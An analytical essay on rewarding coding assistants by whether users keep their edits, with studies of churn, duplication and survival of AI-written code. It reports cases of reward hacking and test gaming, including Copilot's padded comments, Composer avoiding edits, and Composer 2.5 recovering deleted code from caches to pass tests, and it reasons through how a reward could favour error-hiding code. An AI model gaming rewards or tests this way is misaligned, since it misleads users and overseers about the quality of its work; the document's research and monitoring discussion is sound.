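An early version of Copilot's new model wrote long, heavily commented completions. GitHub describes this as reward hacking, and fixed it by limiting comments and penalising unnecessary ones.

Going by GitHub's account, this behaviour seems to have come from whatever GitHub used to score helpfulness, not from a persistence signal. A reward based on retained characters could still encourage it, because comments rarely stop a program from working and developers have little reason to remove them quickly.

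Other developers have dealt with similar behaviour. *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios* (2026) scores completions by their similarity to the correct code, and adds a length-based reward because extra lines could otherwise earn undeserved credit. While training Composer 2 on simulated tasks, Cursor noticed the model leaving long passages of its reasoning in code comments. None of these rewards measured persistence, which suggests that excess length is a general hazard in training coding models.

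Cursor also penalises effort in general. Its length penalty combines the tokens Composer uses for reasoning, tool calls and messages with the number of calls and turns, then applies this formula to the total, x:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

The constants k and q control how quickly the penalty flattens. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, going from 0 to 3 units of effort adds 2 to the penalty, and so does going from 8 to 15. This gives Composer a strong incentive to finish easy tasks quickly but still lets it spend a long time on hard ones. Unlike a persistence rate, the penalty applies whether or not the user keeps the result, so it discourages padding that users wouldn't bother to delete.

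### Whether users expose reward hacking

Jackson and colleagues accept that real-time training gives a model more to exploit, since it learns from the entire system that collects and interprets users' responses. But they expect reward hacking to be exposed when users object to it, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. They argue that if the reward captures what users want, a model that scores higher is better by definition.

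GitHub's experience gives this argument some support. Users' complaints led the company to look beyond acceptance rate and to show fewer next edit suggestions. Anyone using the product could easily see the problem behind each change.

But the published cases of reward hacking don't credit users with finding them.

| Behaviour | Where it arose | How the company found it |
|---|---|---|
| Composer issues broken tool calls | Training on real users | Not stated |
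| Composer asks questions to avoid risky edits | Training on real users | Monitored how often Composer edits |
| GitHub's model writes long, heavily commented completions | Rewards for quality, relevance and helpfulness | Not stated |
| Composer 2 leaves its reasoning in comments, or uses only the terminal | Training on simulated tasks | Monitored behaviour during training |
| Composer 2.5 recovers deleted code from leftover files | Training on simulated tasks | Used AI agents to monitor training |

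The last case comes from Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. Cursor removed features from working codebases and trained the model to rewrite them, with tests to check the result. In one task, the model found a leftover cache from a type checker and worked out the cache's format to recover the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a programming interface. Cursor caught both cases without involving users, so cheating in a simulation can sometimes be detected.

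Users are unlikely to notice a hack that makes code look better than it is. Suppose Composer can write a payment function in two ways. The first reports errors, and users remove it within an hour 10 percent of the time. The second catches every error and returns a default value, so the program appears to run smoothly. Users remove it within an hour only 5 percent of the time, but 30 percent of the time someone has to rewrite it a month later. If an edit scores 1 when it is still there after an hour and −1 when it has been removed, the expected rewards are 0.8 for the first version and 0.9 for the second. Training would favour the version that hides errors, even though the users are real and want working code.

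The inspection problem also arises here, but now each update makes code with hidden faults more common if developers remove it less often than careful code. If users took a week to notice such a fault, Cursor, at one update every five hours, could make more than 30 updates in that time. Their complaints would then probably concern a later task, and the reward for the original edit would remain positive.

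Checking each version before release helps, but it may miss slow changes. Suppose every update lowers code quality by 0.1 points on a test that can only detect a 1-point drop between consecutive versions. Every version would pass, but after a week of more than 30 updates, quality would have fallen by more than 3 points. Comparing each new version with a fixed older one would catch this, provided the test measures that quality. Jackson and colleagues describe the risk as a new version being worse than the previous one, and don't mention comparing with a fixed older version.

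Their argument therefore holds for faults that users notice soon enough and that Cursor can trace to the edit that caused them. For other faults, the reward doesn't meet the condition that it "truly captures what users want".

### Rewards for long tasks

Longer tasks make it harder to tell which of an agent's decisions led to the reward. A session may include hundreds of tool calls, and if the user later deletes the result, the deletion doesn't show whether the agent misread the request, searched the wrong file or made a small slip at the end. Plain policy gradient training makes every action in that session less likely, including the good ones. Over many sessions these errors in assigning credit average out, but a rare mistake barely affects the final reward.

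For Composer 2.5, Cursor added feedback at the point where the model went wrong. If the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor inserts a short hint there, such as a list of available tools, and sees how the hint changes the model's probabilities for its next words. It then trains the model to produce the improved probabilities without the hint. The method works for style and communication as well as tool errors, but someone has to know what the mistake was, and a deletion from the codebase doesn't show that by itself.

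*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes training agents on whatever happens after each action, whether that is a user's reply, a tool's output or a change on the screen. A reply such as "you edited the wrong file" explains the problem and arrives sooner than a measurement of whether the edit persisted, but a user who silently fixes the code provides only the correction.

### Augment's learned reward

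Augment, another company that makes a coding assistant, trained a separate model to judge completions. *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* (Dong, 2024) starts from the standard method, in which people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers would need to make tens of thousands of comparisons, and showing them two completions at a time would interrupt their work. An outside annotator might need a whole day to understand a large codebase well enough to judge a single example.

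Augment instead records the repository's contents and the editor's state at regular intervals, along with the sequence of edits developers make. This lets it reconstruct what a developer was looking at and what they did next. Augment trains a reward model on this record, then trains the completion model to get high scores from the reward model. Dong says this let Augment use 100 times more data than it could have obtained from valid comparison pairs.

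Dong claims that the method improved completions as much as doubling the size of the model or using ten times more data for fine-tuning. But in the caption to his chart, the comparison is to doubling the data, which is a much smaller claim. The chart shows accuracy on Augment's internal benchmark, and Dong doesn't report a test with users. He also doesn't say exactly what the reward model predicts. The reward could depend on whether developers kept a completion or on what they typed instead, since text changes would reveal both.

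A company could solve the problem of delay by training a reward model on last year's edits, whose one-month survival is already known, and using it to score new edits immediately. Training could then stay on-policy while optimizing for a much later outcome. However, the completion model will also learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. If code with tidy comments tended to last longer in the old data, the reward model may overrate tidy comments, and the completion model would learn to write more of them.

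Cursor's staff have discussed similar ideas. ZenML's *Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation and Agent-Based Development Tools* (2025) summarizes one of their conversations and lists possible signals such as whether code "sticks around", whether users switch to another model and whether they leave Cursor. The staff were wary of thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, because the people who click them may not be typical. They were more hopeful about a reward model with access to what the user did after receiving a suggestion, which they thought might allow much longer training before reward hacking set in. Frequently retraining the reward model on new user data would help correct its mistakes, but only those that show up in users' behavior.

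As far as its account shows, GitHub does not use users' behaviour in the reward for its next edit suggestions. A large reasoning model grades each edit, and GitHub regularly reviews the outputs for new kinds of unhelpful edit to add to the grading criteria. Such a grader could penalise duplication before any developer notices it. Its grades can also differ from what developers want, so GitHub still tests candidates on users before release.

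### Learning from code that survived

A company can also train a model to imitate surviving code, without using survival as a reward. Academic work on code completion already relies heavily on finished code. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) explains that completions are often fragments that can't run, so researchers usually compare them with a known correct answer. In a live editor, the nearest equivalent is the code the developer eventually wrote.

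GitHub's first attempt to train a next-edit model used internal pull requests, which contain code that developers had decided to keep. The resulting model was too cautious. It tended not to edit unfinished code or the line a developer was typing, often suggested nothing, and did worse than a general-purpose model without the extra training. GitHub concluded that pull requests leave out the order of edits, abandoned attempts and nearly all cases where the right action is to do nothing. It recorded volunteers' editing sessions instead. Zed, which makes a code editor, had a similar problem with examples based on commits. Even after a language model reconstructed the likely sequence of edits, the examples lacked the typos and changes of mind of real programming.

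To train Zeta2, the edit prediction model it released in March 2026, Zed collected real situations from users who had opted in. A larger model, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, predicted the next edit in about 100,000 of them, and Zeta2 learned to reproduce those predictions rather than what the users wrote next. This avoids rewarding code merely because it survived, but Zeta2 can also pick up Sonnet's faults. Sonnet tended to treat a few newly typed characters as a mistake and delete them, and Zed had to rewrite Sonnet's instructions repeatedly to stop this.

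Zed has since experimented with using survival again. *How We Built Zeta2* (Kunkle, 2026) describes "settled data", a copy of the code around a prediction, taken once the developer has gone ten seconds without editing that area. Some of this code has little to do with the original situation, because the developer changed their mind or an agent rewrote everything. To filter the data, Zed generates about 50 predictions from the original situation and measures how far each is from the settled code, using Levenshtein distance or a similar measure.

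If none of the predictions is close to the settled code, that code was probably unpredictable, and the example is noise. If the predictions are very close, the model can already predict it. The useful examples fall in between, such as when the developer used a function that became available after the model's original training data ended. Even then, Zed generally trains on the prediction closest to the settled code instead of the settled code itself, so the target is still something the model could have predicted.

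Ten seconds without an edit mostly shows that the developer has moved on, at least for the moment. Zed doesn't check whether the code later reaches a commit, although Kunkle says it could. The company is also testing a kept rate, which measures how many of the prediction's characters remain in the settled version, and a count of the errors the editor detects before and after. The error count could catch a prediction that the developer kept even though it broke something, provided the editor's checks can detect the fault.

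## Churn and duplication across whole codebases

Editor telemetry usually stops at the commit, so evidence about later problems has to come from version history. That history covers every line in a codebase and often goes back years, but it rarely records which lines an assistant wrote. Researchers have therefore looked at trends across many codebases, or compared people and projects that use AI with those that don't.

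### GitClear's reports

The best-known trend figures come from GitClear, which sells software for analysing developers' work. GitClear (2024) examined 153 million changed lines of code from January 2020 to December 2023. According to the news site DevClass, about two thirds of the lines came from private companies that agreed to share anonymised data. The rest came from open-source projects, mostly those of Google, Facebook and Microsoft. GitClear sorted the lines into added, updated, deleted, copied and moved code, and excluded what it considered noise, such as blank lines and code committed to several branches.

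GitClear measures churn over two weeks. It projected that churn in 2024 would be double the 2021 level, which it treated as its baseline for the period before AI assistants. Added and copied lines were also increasing relative to updated, deleted and moved lines. A fall in moved lines matters because developers often move code into a function that the whole program can share. William Harding, GitClear's chief executive, told LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, that moved code is a "signature of code reuse".

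The next edition, GitClear's *2025 AI Assistant Code Quality Report* (2025), found more duplicated blocks and more churn. It drew on 211 million lines, according to GitClear's *Atlas of Developer Analytics*. Moved code continued to fall, from 25 percent of changed lines in 2021 to below 10 percent in 2024. It fell 44 percent in the last year, as Bowley notes in *Gitclear’s latest report indicates GenAI is having a negative impact on code*, and copied lines outnumbered moved lines for the first time. Maric (2026) reports that duplication rose from 8.3 to 12.3 percent.

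The newest edition, which GitClear produced with the developer-tools company GitKraken, covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports these results:

| Measure | What GitClear counts | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication | Repeats of five or more consecutive meaningful lines | +81% |
| Moved code | Existing code that developers move or refactor | −70% |
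| Legacy refactoring | Changes to code that nobody had touched for over 12 months | −74% |
| Functional connectivity | Calls to other functions in new commits | −35% |
| Error masking | Code that suppresses signs of unexpected input | +47% |

Harding said that churn had risen "only somewhat" and that duplication was growing more slowly than before. LeadDev doesn't give a figure for churn. Churn is the GitClear measure most closely related to retention, and it now seems to be one of the less worrying ones. Retention doesn't measure duplication, which has risen by 81 percent.

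The increase in error masking is similar to the earlier example of a payment function that stays in the codebase longer because it hides its errors. GitClear's figure can't show that training on retention caused the increase, because it covers commits of every kind and some of the new error handling is presumably justified.

### Objections to the trend

GitClear sells tools for measuring code quality, so it benefits when managers worry about it. A public working note from GitClear (2025) lists possible ways to "frame" that year's results, including asking whether readers would let a junior developer paste thousands of lines into their repository. Companies commonly prepare a message for the press, and doing so doesn't make the counts wrong, but outsiders can't check most of the data because it comes from private codebases. To its credit, GitClear has also published results favourable to AI.

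A more serious problem is that the reports show a trend over time, and much besides AI changed between 2020 and 2026. The makeup of the sample may have changed as it grew. GitClear reports that the median startup developer produces 89 percent more lasting code than the median developer at a large enterprise, so a larger share of startups in the sample would shift the averages even if no developer worked differently.

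The moved share can also fall because the total grows. If developers changed 100 lines in 2021 and moved 25 of them, and now change 250 lines and still move 25, the moved share drops from 25 to 10 percent. This probably explains only part of the decline, though. According to a press summary by Edd Gent, which GitClear reproduces, durable code has increased by about 10 percent for most engineers since 2022. Durable code excludes lines that developers delete or rewrite within weeks, so the total may have grown faster, but the 150 percent growth in the example seems unlikely.

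The baseline has also changed between editions. GitClear's first report treated 2021 as the pre-AI year, while LeadDev compares the 2026 results with "pre-AI" times even though the data starts in 2023. Copilot already had enough users by early 2022 for GitHub to email a survey to more than 17,000 of them. The percentages from different editions therefore can't be combined into one series.

The main weakness is in attributing these trends to AI. The yearly levels of AI adoption came from Stack Overflow and JetBrains surveys, according to slides from a GitClear talk, LeadDev's *Three Themes of AI Code Sabotage* (2025). Any measure that rose steadily over the same few years would correlate strongly with those levels.

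The newest edition estimates that AI-assisted commits make up a quarter of all commits. If all commits are the same size and duplication hasn't changed in the other three quarters, AI-assisted commits must contain roughly 4.2 times the old level of duplication to produce an overall rise of 81 percent (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 4.24 = 1.81).

The same calculation doesn't explain the 70 percent drop in moved code. Even if AI-assisted commits contained no moved code, they would lower the overall figure by only 25 percent. To account for the whole drop, they would have to contain 70 percent of all changed lines, which would make them about seven times as large as other commits. Otherwise, developers must also be moving less code in commits that GitClear doesn't count as AI-assisted, perhaps because they use AI there without leaving a trace or because something unrelated to AI has changed.

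Tracking individual lines avoids much of this uncertainty. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tracked them in *Will It Survive?* and did not find that developers modify lines written by agents sooner than lines written by people.

### Churn among heavy users of AI

GitClear later began collecting usage data directly from Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code. *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026) used this data to compare developers on commercial teams by how much they used AI each week. The data covers 2,172 developer-weeks from September to December 2025. "Diff Delta" is GitClear's score for how much substantive, lasting change a developer makes.

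| Weekly average | Non-users | Regular users | Power users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff Delta | 221 | 938 | 3,084 |
| Churned lines | 9 | 87 | 173 |
| Churned lines per 100 points of Diff Delta | 4.1 | 9.3 | 5.6 |
| Minutes of colleagues' review time | 133 | 416 | 482 |

The third row is calculated from the two above it. Regular users produced much more lasting code than non-users, but they also rewrote or deleted much more of what they had just written. Their churn relative to lasting output was more than double that of non-users. This ratio was lower for power users, although Harding warns that this group was very small.

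These differences mostly reflect who uses AI. Harding thinks regular users are more often senior engineers or startup employees, and that people use AI more in weeks when they are already working intensively. On a combined measure of output, regular users produced 4.2 times as much as non-users, but only about 25 percent more than they themselves had produced a year earlier. The ninefold difference in churn also comes from comparing different people, so AI's effect on churn could be much smaller.

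Churn isn't always waste, because a rough draft can help even if the developer soon rewrites it. Harding lists changing requirements as another cause of churn. He also suggests that heavy churn may come from senior developers polishing AI code before their colleagues review it, which would fit review time increasing less than output (3.1 times against 4.2 times).

Regular users produced 4.1 times as many copied lines, almost exactly in proportion to their output. Harding suspects that experienced developers notice duplication and remove it, and predicts that duplication will become a bigger problem as less experienced developers take up AI.

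### Projects that adopted Cursor

Comparing the same project before and after it adopts a tool removes many of these differences. He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, searched GitHub for the configuration files that set Cursor's behavior in a project, and used the first commit of such a file as the adoption date. They found 806 projects with at least 10 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) that had adopted Cursor, most of them between August 2024 and March 2025.

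They matched these with 1,380 projects that had not adopted Cursor but used the same main programming language and had similar activity over the previous six months. They then compared how much each group changed, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if warnings rose by 50 percent in adopting projects and 15 percent in the matched ones, the estimated effect would be a 30 percent increase (1.50 / 1.15 = 1.30). This isolates the effect of Cursor only if both groups would have changed at the same rate without it. That assumption is more believable because the two groups had similar trends before adoption.

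The researchers measured quality with SonarQube, a program that checks code for likely problems without running it. Its complexity score estimates how hard code is to understand. The ranges below are 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of adopting Cursor | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +2.6% | −6% to +12% |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% | +4% to +58% |
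| SonarQube warnings | +30.3% | +18% to +44% |
| Code complexity | +41.6% | +27% to +57% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | −2% to +17% |

Developers added three to five times as many lines in the first month. That increase disappeared after two months, but the extra warnings and complexity remained. The effects on quality were stronger in projects where the people who edited the Cursor files had made at least 80 percent of the commits, which supports the view that Cursor was responsible.

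Warnings and complexity are totals for the whole codebase, so they tend to rise when a project grows. When a second analysis accounted for growth, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings. Projects that adopted Cursor got more warnings mainly because they had more code. But complexity was still about 9 percent higher than in similar projects with the same growth, so the code itself seems to have been harder to understand.

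He, Miller and colleagues also estimate that extra complexity and warnings slow later development. This slowdown can't explain why the speed gain disappeared so quickly, because cancelling the gain would have taken roughly a threefold increase in complexity or a fivefold increase in warnings. They suspect that many developers also became frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it.

The study can't show how much anyone used Cursor after committing the file, and some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools. Half of the adopting projects had three or fewer contributors, so code review may have been lighter than in a company. The data ends in August 2025, a month before Cursor described training Tab on users' reactions. The models have changed a lot since then, and the results don't show whether Composer's later training on user feedback raised or lowered complexity.

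### Duplication in new code and in old

The Cursor study found no significant rise in duplication, while GitClear reports an 81 percent increase. These results can both be true, partly because the Cursor study used SonarQube to measure duplication across all of a project's code, whereas GitClear looks at changes. Suppose a fifth of a codebase is new, and the new part has 81 percent more duplication than the old. Duplication across the whole codebase then rises by 16 percent (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1.81 = 1.16), which is within the Cursor study's range.

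Old code can hide other problems in the same way. Software Improvement Group's *State of Software 2026* (2026) estimates that AI generated 1.9 percent of the code that enterprises run in production, and that this code has about twice as many security violations as human-written code. The estimates come from another company that sells code analysis. If they are right, AI code has raised the total number of violations by only about 2 percent so far, and an average across the whole codebase would barely change.

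The tools also define duplicates differently. SonarQube usually requires ten identical statements in a row or 100 identical tokens, while GitClear requires five lines. Both look for repeated text, so they can miss functions that do the same job with different code, which researchers call Type-4 clones. For example, if one function adds up prices in a loop and another uses a built-in sum, a developer still has to update both when the tax rules change.

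*More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) looked for Type-4 clones in pull requests and found more redundancy in those from AI agents than in those from human developers. It also found that reviewers' comments on the agents' pull requests were less negative in tone. It concludes that plausible-looking code can distract reviewers from poor design. Reviewers may also write more neutrally to software than to a colleague, so tone is an uncertain guide to how carefully they read the code. Either way, the result gives little reason to expect reviewers to remove this kind of duplication.

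*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) uses a benchmark, RepoReuse, to study how agents come to duplicate code. An agent receives a series of requirements for a real repository, and the code it writes stays there for later steps. At each step, the benchmark runs tests and measures whether the agent found the relevant existing code, whether it reused that code, and how much redundancy it left. In an example from the paper, an agent should reuse two pieces of the repository's code and two of its own earlier functions, but it reuses one of each and rewrites the others. All the tests pass, although both reuse rates are only one half.

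As their own code filled the workspace, agents increasingly relied on function signatures and prior expectations to decide what to reuse, instead of rereading the code. A signature gives a function's name and inputs but not what it does inside, so an agent could easily conclude that an existing function doesn't fit. This suggests that duplication could build up over a long project even if each step looks successful.

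### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a sharp fall in quality. It has the same first author as the Cursor study and examines a mid-sized software company that set out in June 2025 to double its merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

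The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase that includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. After comparing developers with their own earlier work and with colleagues in the same months, the researchers attribute about a 1.46-fold increase to AI. Developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting up their work, because the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

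The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. In a less strict version of the analysis, each developer opened an estimated 1.8 times as many pull requests as before, and 1.4 times as many reverts, at the level of AI use in April 2026.

Bug fixes rose faster, to 2.6 times their previous number. Before the target, developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month, of which 2.9, or 14 percent, were bug fixes. Applying the two multiples gives about 7.5 out of 38, or 20 percent. The researchers can't tell whether the extra fixes were for old bugs or for bugs in new AI code. Part of the rise may also come from AI tools writing clearer titles, since the researchers identified fixes partly by their titles.

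They therefore checked what developers did in the week after merging an AI-labelled pull request. The author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other pull requests, and 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. The difference between these two increases could easily be chance (p = 0.78). Faulty code should lead to more fixes, but there is no obvious reason for it to lead to more features, so the similar increases suggest that these authors were just busier. The test is coarse because the researchers couldn't see whether a fix changed the same files as the earlier pull request.

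Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Reverts did not increase, which suggests that weaker review did not let through many obvious faults. But colleagues who never read the code may also be slower to notice subtler faults after the merge.

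Churn can also rise while the revert rate stays flat, because a revert undoes a whole change. If a developer merges 60 lines and rewrites 20 of them the next day, churn rises but the revert rate doesn't. He, Agarwal and colleagues didn't measure churn or duplication, and they say their measures can't rule out harm to quality. Their results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, at least at a company with unlimited AI budgets and many new repositories.

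### How retention and rework can rise together

A company can see retention improve and still spend more time on rework. For example, a team's assistant might insert twice as much code as before, and developers might keep a larger share of it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lines inserted | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share kept at ten minutes | 80% | 90% |
| Lines kept at ten minutes | 800 | 1,800 |
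| Share of kept lines reworked within two weeks | 10% | 12% |
| Lines reworked | 80 | 216 |
| Lines kept and not reworked | 720 | 1,584 |

The team now reworks 136 more lines than before. At the old rework rate of 10 percent, the 1,800 kept lines would have led to 180 lines of rework, 100 more than before. Of those 100 lines, 80 come from inserting more code and 20 from keeping a larger share of it. The higher rework rate accounts for the other 36.

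The split depends somewhat on the order of calculation. If the rate rises first, while the team still has 800 kept lines, it adds 16 lines of rework, and the larger volume then adds 120. Ratios don't depend on the order. Insertions doubled, retention rose by a factor of 1.125 and the rework rate rose by a factor of 1.2. Multiplied together, these give 2.7, the ratio of 216 to 80.

In this example, retention may still be an accurate signal about the assistant. The share of inserted lines that last two weeks without rework rises from 72 to 79 percent, and the team gains 864 more such lines. The additional rework cancels that gain only if fixing a line loses the team more than about six times the value that a lasting line adds (864 / 136 = 6.4). That could happen with a serious fault in a payment system, but probably not with the wording of a button.

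The average rework rate can also hide a much higher rate among the newly retained lines. If retention had stayed at 80 percent, developers would have kept 1,600 of the 2,000 lines and, at the old rate, reworked 160. The other 200 kept lines must account for the remaining 56 lines of rework, a rate of 28 percent. This might happen if developers became less careful and kept lines that they would previously have deleted, which would raise retention by 10 points but the overall rework rate by only 2.

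The table below divides the published results into volume and rate in the same way. Its last column is the product of the two before it, apart from rounding.

| Comparison | Outcome | Change in volume | Change in rate | Change in outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | Reworked lines | × 2.25 | × 1.20 | × 2.7 |
| Harding, regular users and non-users | Churned lines | × 4.2 | × 2.24 | × 9.4 |
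| Harding, regular users and non-users | Copied lines | × 4.2 | × 0.98 | × 4.1 |
| He, Agarwal and colleagues | Reverts | × 1.8 | × 0.78 | × 1.4 |
| He, Agarwal and colleagues | Bug fixes | × 1.8 | × 1.44 | × 2.6 |

More code raises the total for every outcome, but the rates don't all move in the same direction. More AI code can therefore mean more rework in total even when each line is no worse. The total matters for planning because a team has to do that work, but the rate is more informative for judging whether an assistant writes worse code.

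### Whether anyone has measured both

No published study appears to measure both retention in the editor and later churn on the same code, so the claim that the two can rise together is an inference from separate sources. The retention gains come from Cursor's and Microsoft's own users, while the figures on churn, duplication and complexity come from other developers, often using older models.

Some studies come close. Harding measures churn and lasting output (Diff Delta) for the same developers, but Diff Delta is an amount of code, not a retention rate, and he doesn't follow individual lines. Baumann and colleagues follow lines written by agents, but only up to the commit. The study by He, Agarwal and colleagues had both the company's pull requests and records of the lines developers accepted in Cursor, but lacked the file-level data to connect them.

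Other companies may already have the data to check whether developers later rewrite the AI code they keep. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) combines about two years of telemetry from editors, version control and incident management systems. But it relates AI adoption to outcomes across teams, and a team average can't show whether the lines developers kept are the ones they later rewrote. A team might keep more of its AI code while all of its churn comes from code that people typed themselves.

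The long experiment described earlier, which would follow edits from the editor into the version history, could test this directly. Researchers could compare edits that developers left untouched for ten minutes with edits they corrected in that time, and see which needed more work over the following weeks. If the untouched edits needed less, retention would be a useful early sign of quality. If they needed more, the early corrections probably fixed faults that would otherwise have surfaced later.

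## How long merged agent code survives compared with human code

Once a team has merged code, anyone with a copy of the repository can follow each line through the version history. Several groups of researchers did this in 2026, partly because GitClear's churn figures suggested that teams soon discard code written with AI. Some found that agent code lasts longer than human code, while others found that it lasts about as long or not as long. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they measured survival.

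### How survival analysis works

Researchers study how long merged code lasts using survival analysis, a set of methods that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. A line's survival is measured from the merge of the pull request that added it to the first later commit that changes or deletes it.

Many lines are still unmodified when a study ends. Researchers call these censored, because they know only how long the lines have lasted so far. Suppose a study follows ten lines. Someone modifies two of them on day 20 and another on day 200. The team merged three of the others later than the rest, so those three are only 160 days old when the study ends.

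Suppose that of 10 merged lines, four survive 200 days, three are deleted sooner, and three are still in place but have been tracked for only 160 days. The 200-day survival rate depends on how researchers treat the last three. Counting them as survivors gives 7 out of 10, or 70 percent, but some may be deleted before day 200. Leaving them out gives 4 out of 7, or 57 percent, but ignores the 160 days they did last.

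The Kaplan-Meier method uses each line for as long as the study observes it. Eight of ten lines survive day 20. By day 200, five lines are still under observation, and four of them survive that day. The estimate is therefore 8/10 × 4/5, or 64 percent. In general,

S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ) over every time tᵢ up to t,

where dᵢ is the number of lines that someone modifies at time tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number still unmodified and under observation just before. Plotting S(t) gives a curve that steps down with each modification.

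Researchers usually compare two groups by estimating a hazard ratio. The hazard is the chance that someone modifies a line at a given moment, if nobody has modified it yet. If developers modify 1 in 1,000 of the remaining human lines on a given day, a hazard ratio of 0.8 means they modify 0.8 in 1,000 of the remaining agent lines. A ratio below 1 means that agent lines last longer. If the ratio stays constant, the surviving share of agent lines is the human share raised to the power of the ratio. For example, when 70 percent of human lines survive, a ratio of 0.83 means that 74 percent of agent lines do (0.70^0.83 = 0.74).

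The Cox model is the standard tool for estimating the ratio. Some projects rewrite their code much faster than others, and the model can account for this by giving each repository its own underlying rate of change, so that it compares agent lines only with human lines in the same project.

Researchers also need to know when each modification happened. The `git blame` command lists the commit that last changed each line of a file. Run in reverse from the merge, it lists the last commit in which each line still existed, so any modification came after that commit.

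### How one pull request can reverse a result

In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues give an example of a repository with 100 human pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later. The other 99 add 10 lines each, which nobody ever modifies. The share of human code that was modified is 91 percent if every line counts equally (10,000 of 10,990 lines), but 1 percent if every pull request counts equally.

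Suppose the repository also has 100 agent pull requests of 10 lines each, and developers rewrite five of them. They have then modified 5 percent of the agent code, whether measured by lines or by pull requests. Agent code therefore looks far more durable than human code when measured by lines, but less durable when measured by pull requests.

Rahman and colleagues' main analysis counts each pull request once. Their data comes from AIDev, a collection of pull requests from public GitHub projects, with labels for those made by five coding agents. They selected established projects with both agent and human pull requests and left out generated files and third-party code. This gave them 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 repositories. They followed every line until the end of 2025, at least five months after its merge.

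The analysis separates Devin, which its maker markets as an autonomous engineer, from "supervised assistants" (Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code), where a developer starts each task and reviews the result. The table gives hazard ratios for agent code relative to human code in the same repository, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| | Each pull request counted once | Each line counted once |
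|---|---|---|
| All agents | 0.83 (0.75 to 0.93) | 0.91 (0.69 to 1.20) |
| Supervised assistants | 0.76 (0.65 to 0.87) | 0.80 (0.60 to 1.07) |
| Devin | 0.95 (0.82 to 1.11) | 1.06 (0.65 to 1.71) |

When each pull request is counted once, supervised assistants' lines last longer than human lines, while Devin's lines don't differ detectably from human ones. None of the differences is statistically significant when each line is counted once instead, because every interval includes 1.

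The agents' advantage also took time to appear. Within 14 days, developers had modified 8.3 percent of supervised assistants' lines, 12.0 percent of Devin's and 9.6 percent of human lines. For all agents together, the hazard ratio relative to human code was 1.01 in that period, so a company that measured survival over only two weeks would have seen almost no overall difference. The ratio fell to 0.85 between then and day 90, and to 0.65 afterwards.

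Some of the advantage comes from where agents put their code. Tests made up 35.6 percent of supervised assistants' lines, compared with 24.1 percent of human lines, and developers modify test code later than other code. When Rahman and colleagues adjusted for each file's history and whether it was a test, the ratio for all agents rose from 0.83 to 0.88.

The same study also tested how well models could predict which agent-edited files someone would later modify. A model that used only a file's size and recent changes ranked a modified file above an unmodified one 78 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for a model that used the words in the code and 50 percent for guessing. So a line's survival depends heavily on how often its file changes, and an agent could improve its survival figures by adding code to files that rarely change.

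Differences in merge dates also complicate the comparison. Half of the supervised assistants' pull requests were less than six weeks old at the end of July 2025, whereas the median human or Devin pull request dates from 9 April. Among pull requests merged from 16 May onwards, Devin's lines also lasted longer than human ones, with a ratio of 0.61. The difference between Devin and the supervised assistants may therefore partly reflect when teams used them.

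All of these pull requests date from before August 2025, so the results don't cover the agents that developers use now. The results also cover only code that passed review, which is probably better than the agents' average output because reviewers reject agent pull requests more often than human ones.

### Conflicting results from other studies

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) compares its results with those of five other research groups. One of these, Popescu and colleagues, found that human code survives longer than agent code. According to Rahman and colleagues, that group checked whether the lines in a pull request's first commit were unchanged after three days, one week and three weeks. Human commits kept all their lines more often than commits from each of five agents, but the differences were small.

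In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) studied 37,623 pull requests from 2,807 repositories and found that results differed by agent. Teams reverted 6.1 percent of Codex's pull requests, about half the rate for human ones. Kraishan also measured churn by counting later commits to the file each pull request had changed most. Rahman and colleagues report that Claude Code had the lowest churn, Copilot and Cursor had less than humans, and Codex and Devin had about as much as humans. The two Codex results are compatible because most churn doesn't involve a revert.

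Kraishan's good result for Claude Code seems to contradict Popescu and colleagues, who found that its commits survived less often than human ones. The size of Claude Code's pull requests may partly explain the difference. Kraishan divides the number of later commits by the number of lines the pull request changed, so a 1,000-line pull request with five later commits scores better than a 50-line one with a single later commit. In Rahman and colleagues' data, Claude Code's pull requests added about 1,550 lines on average, compared with 285 for human ones.

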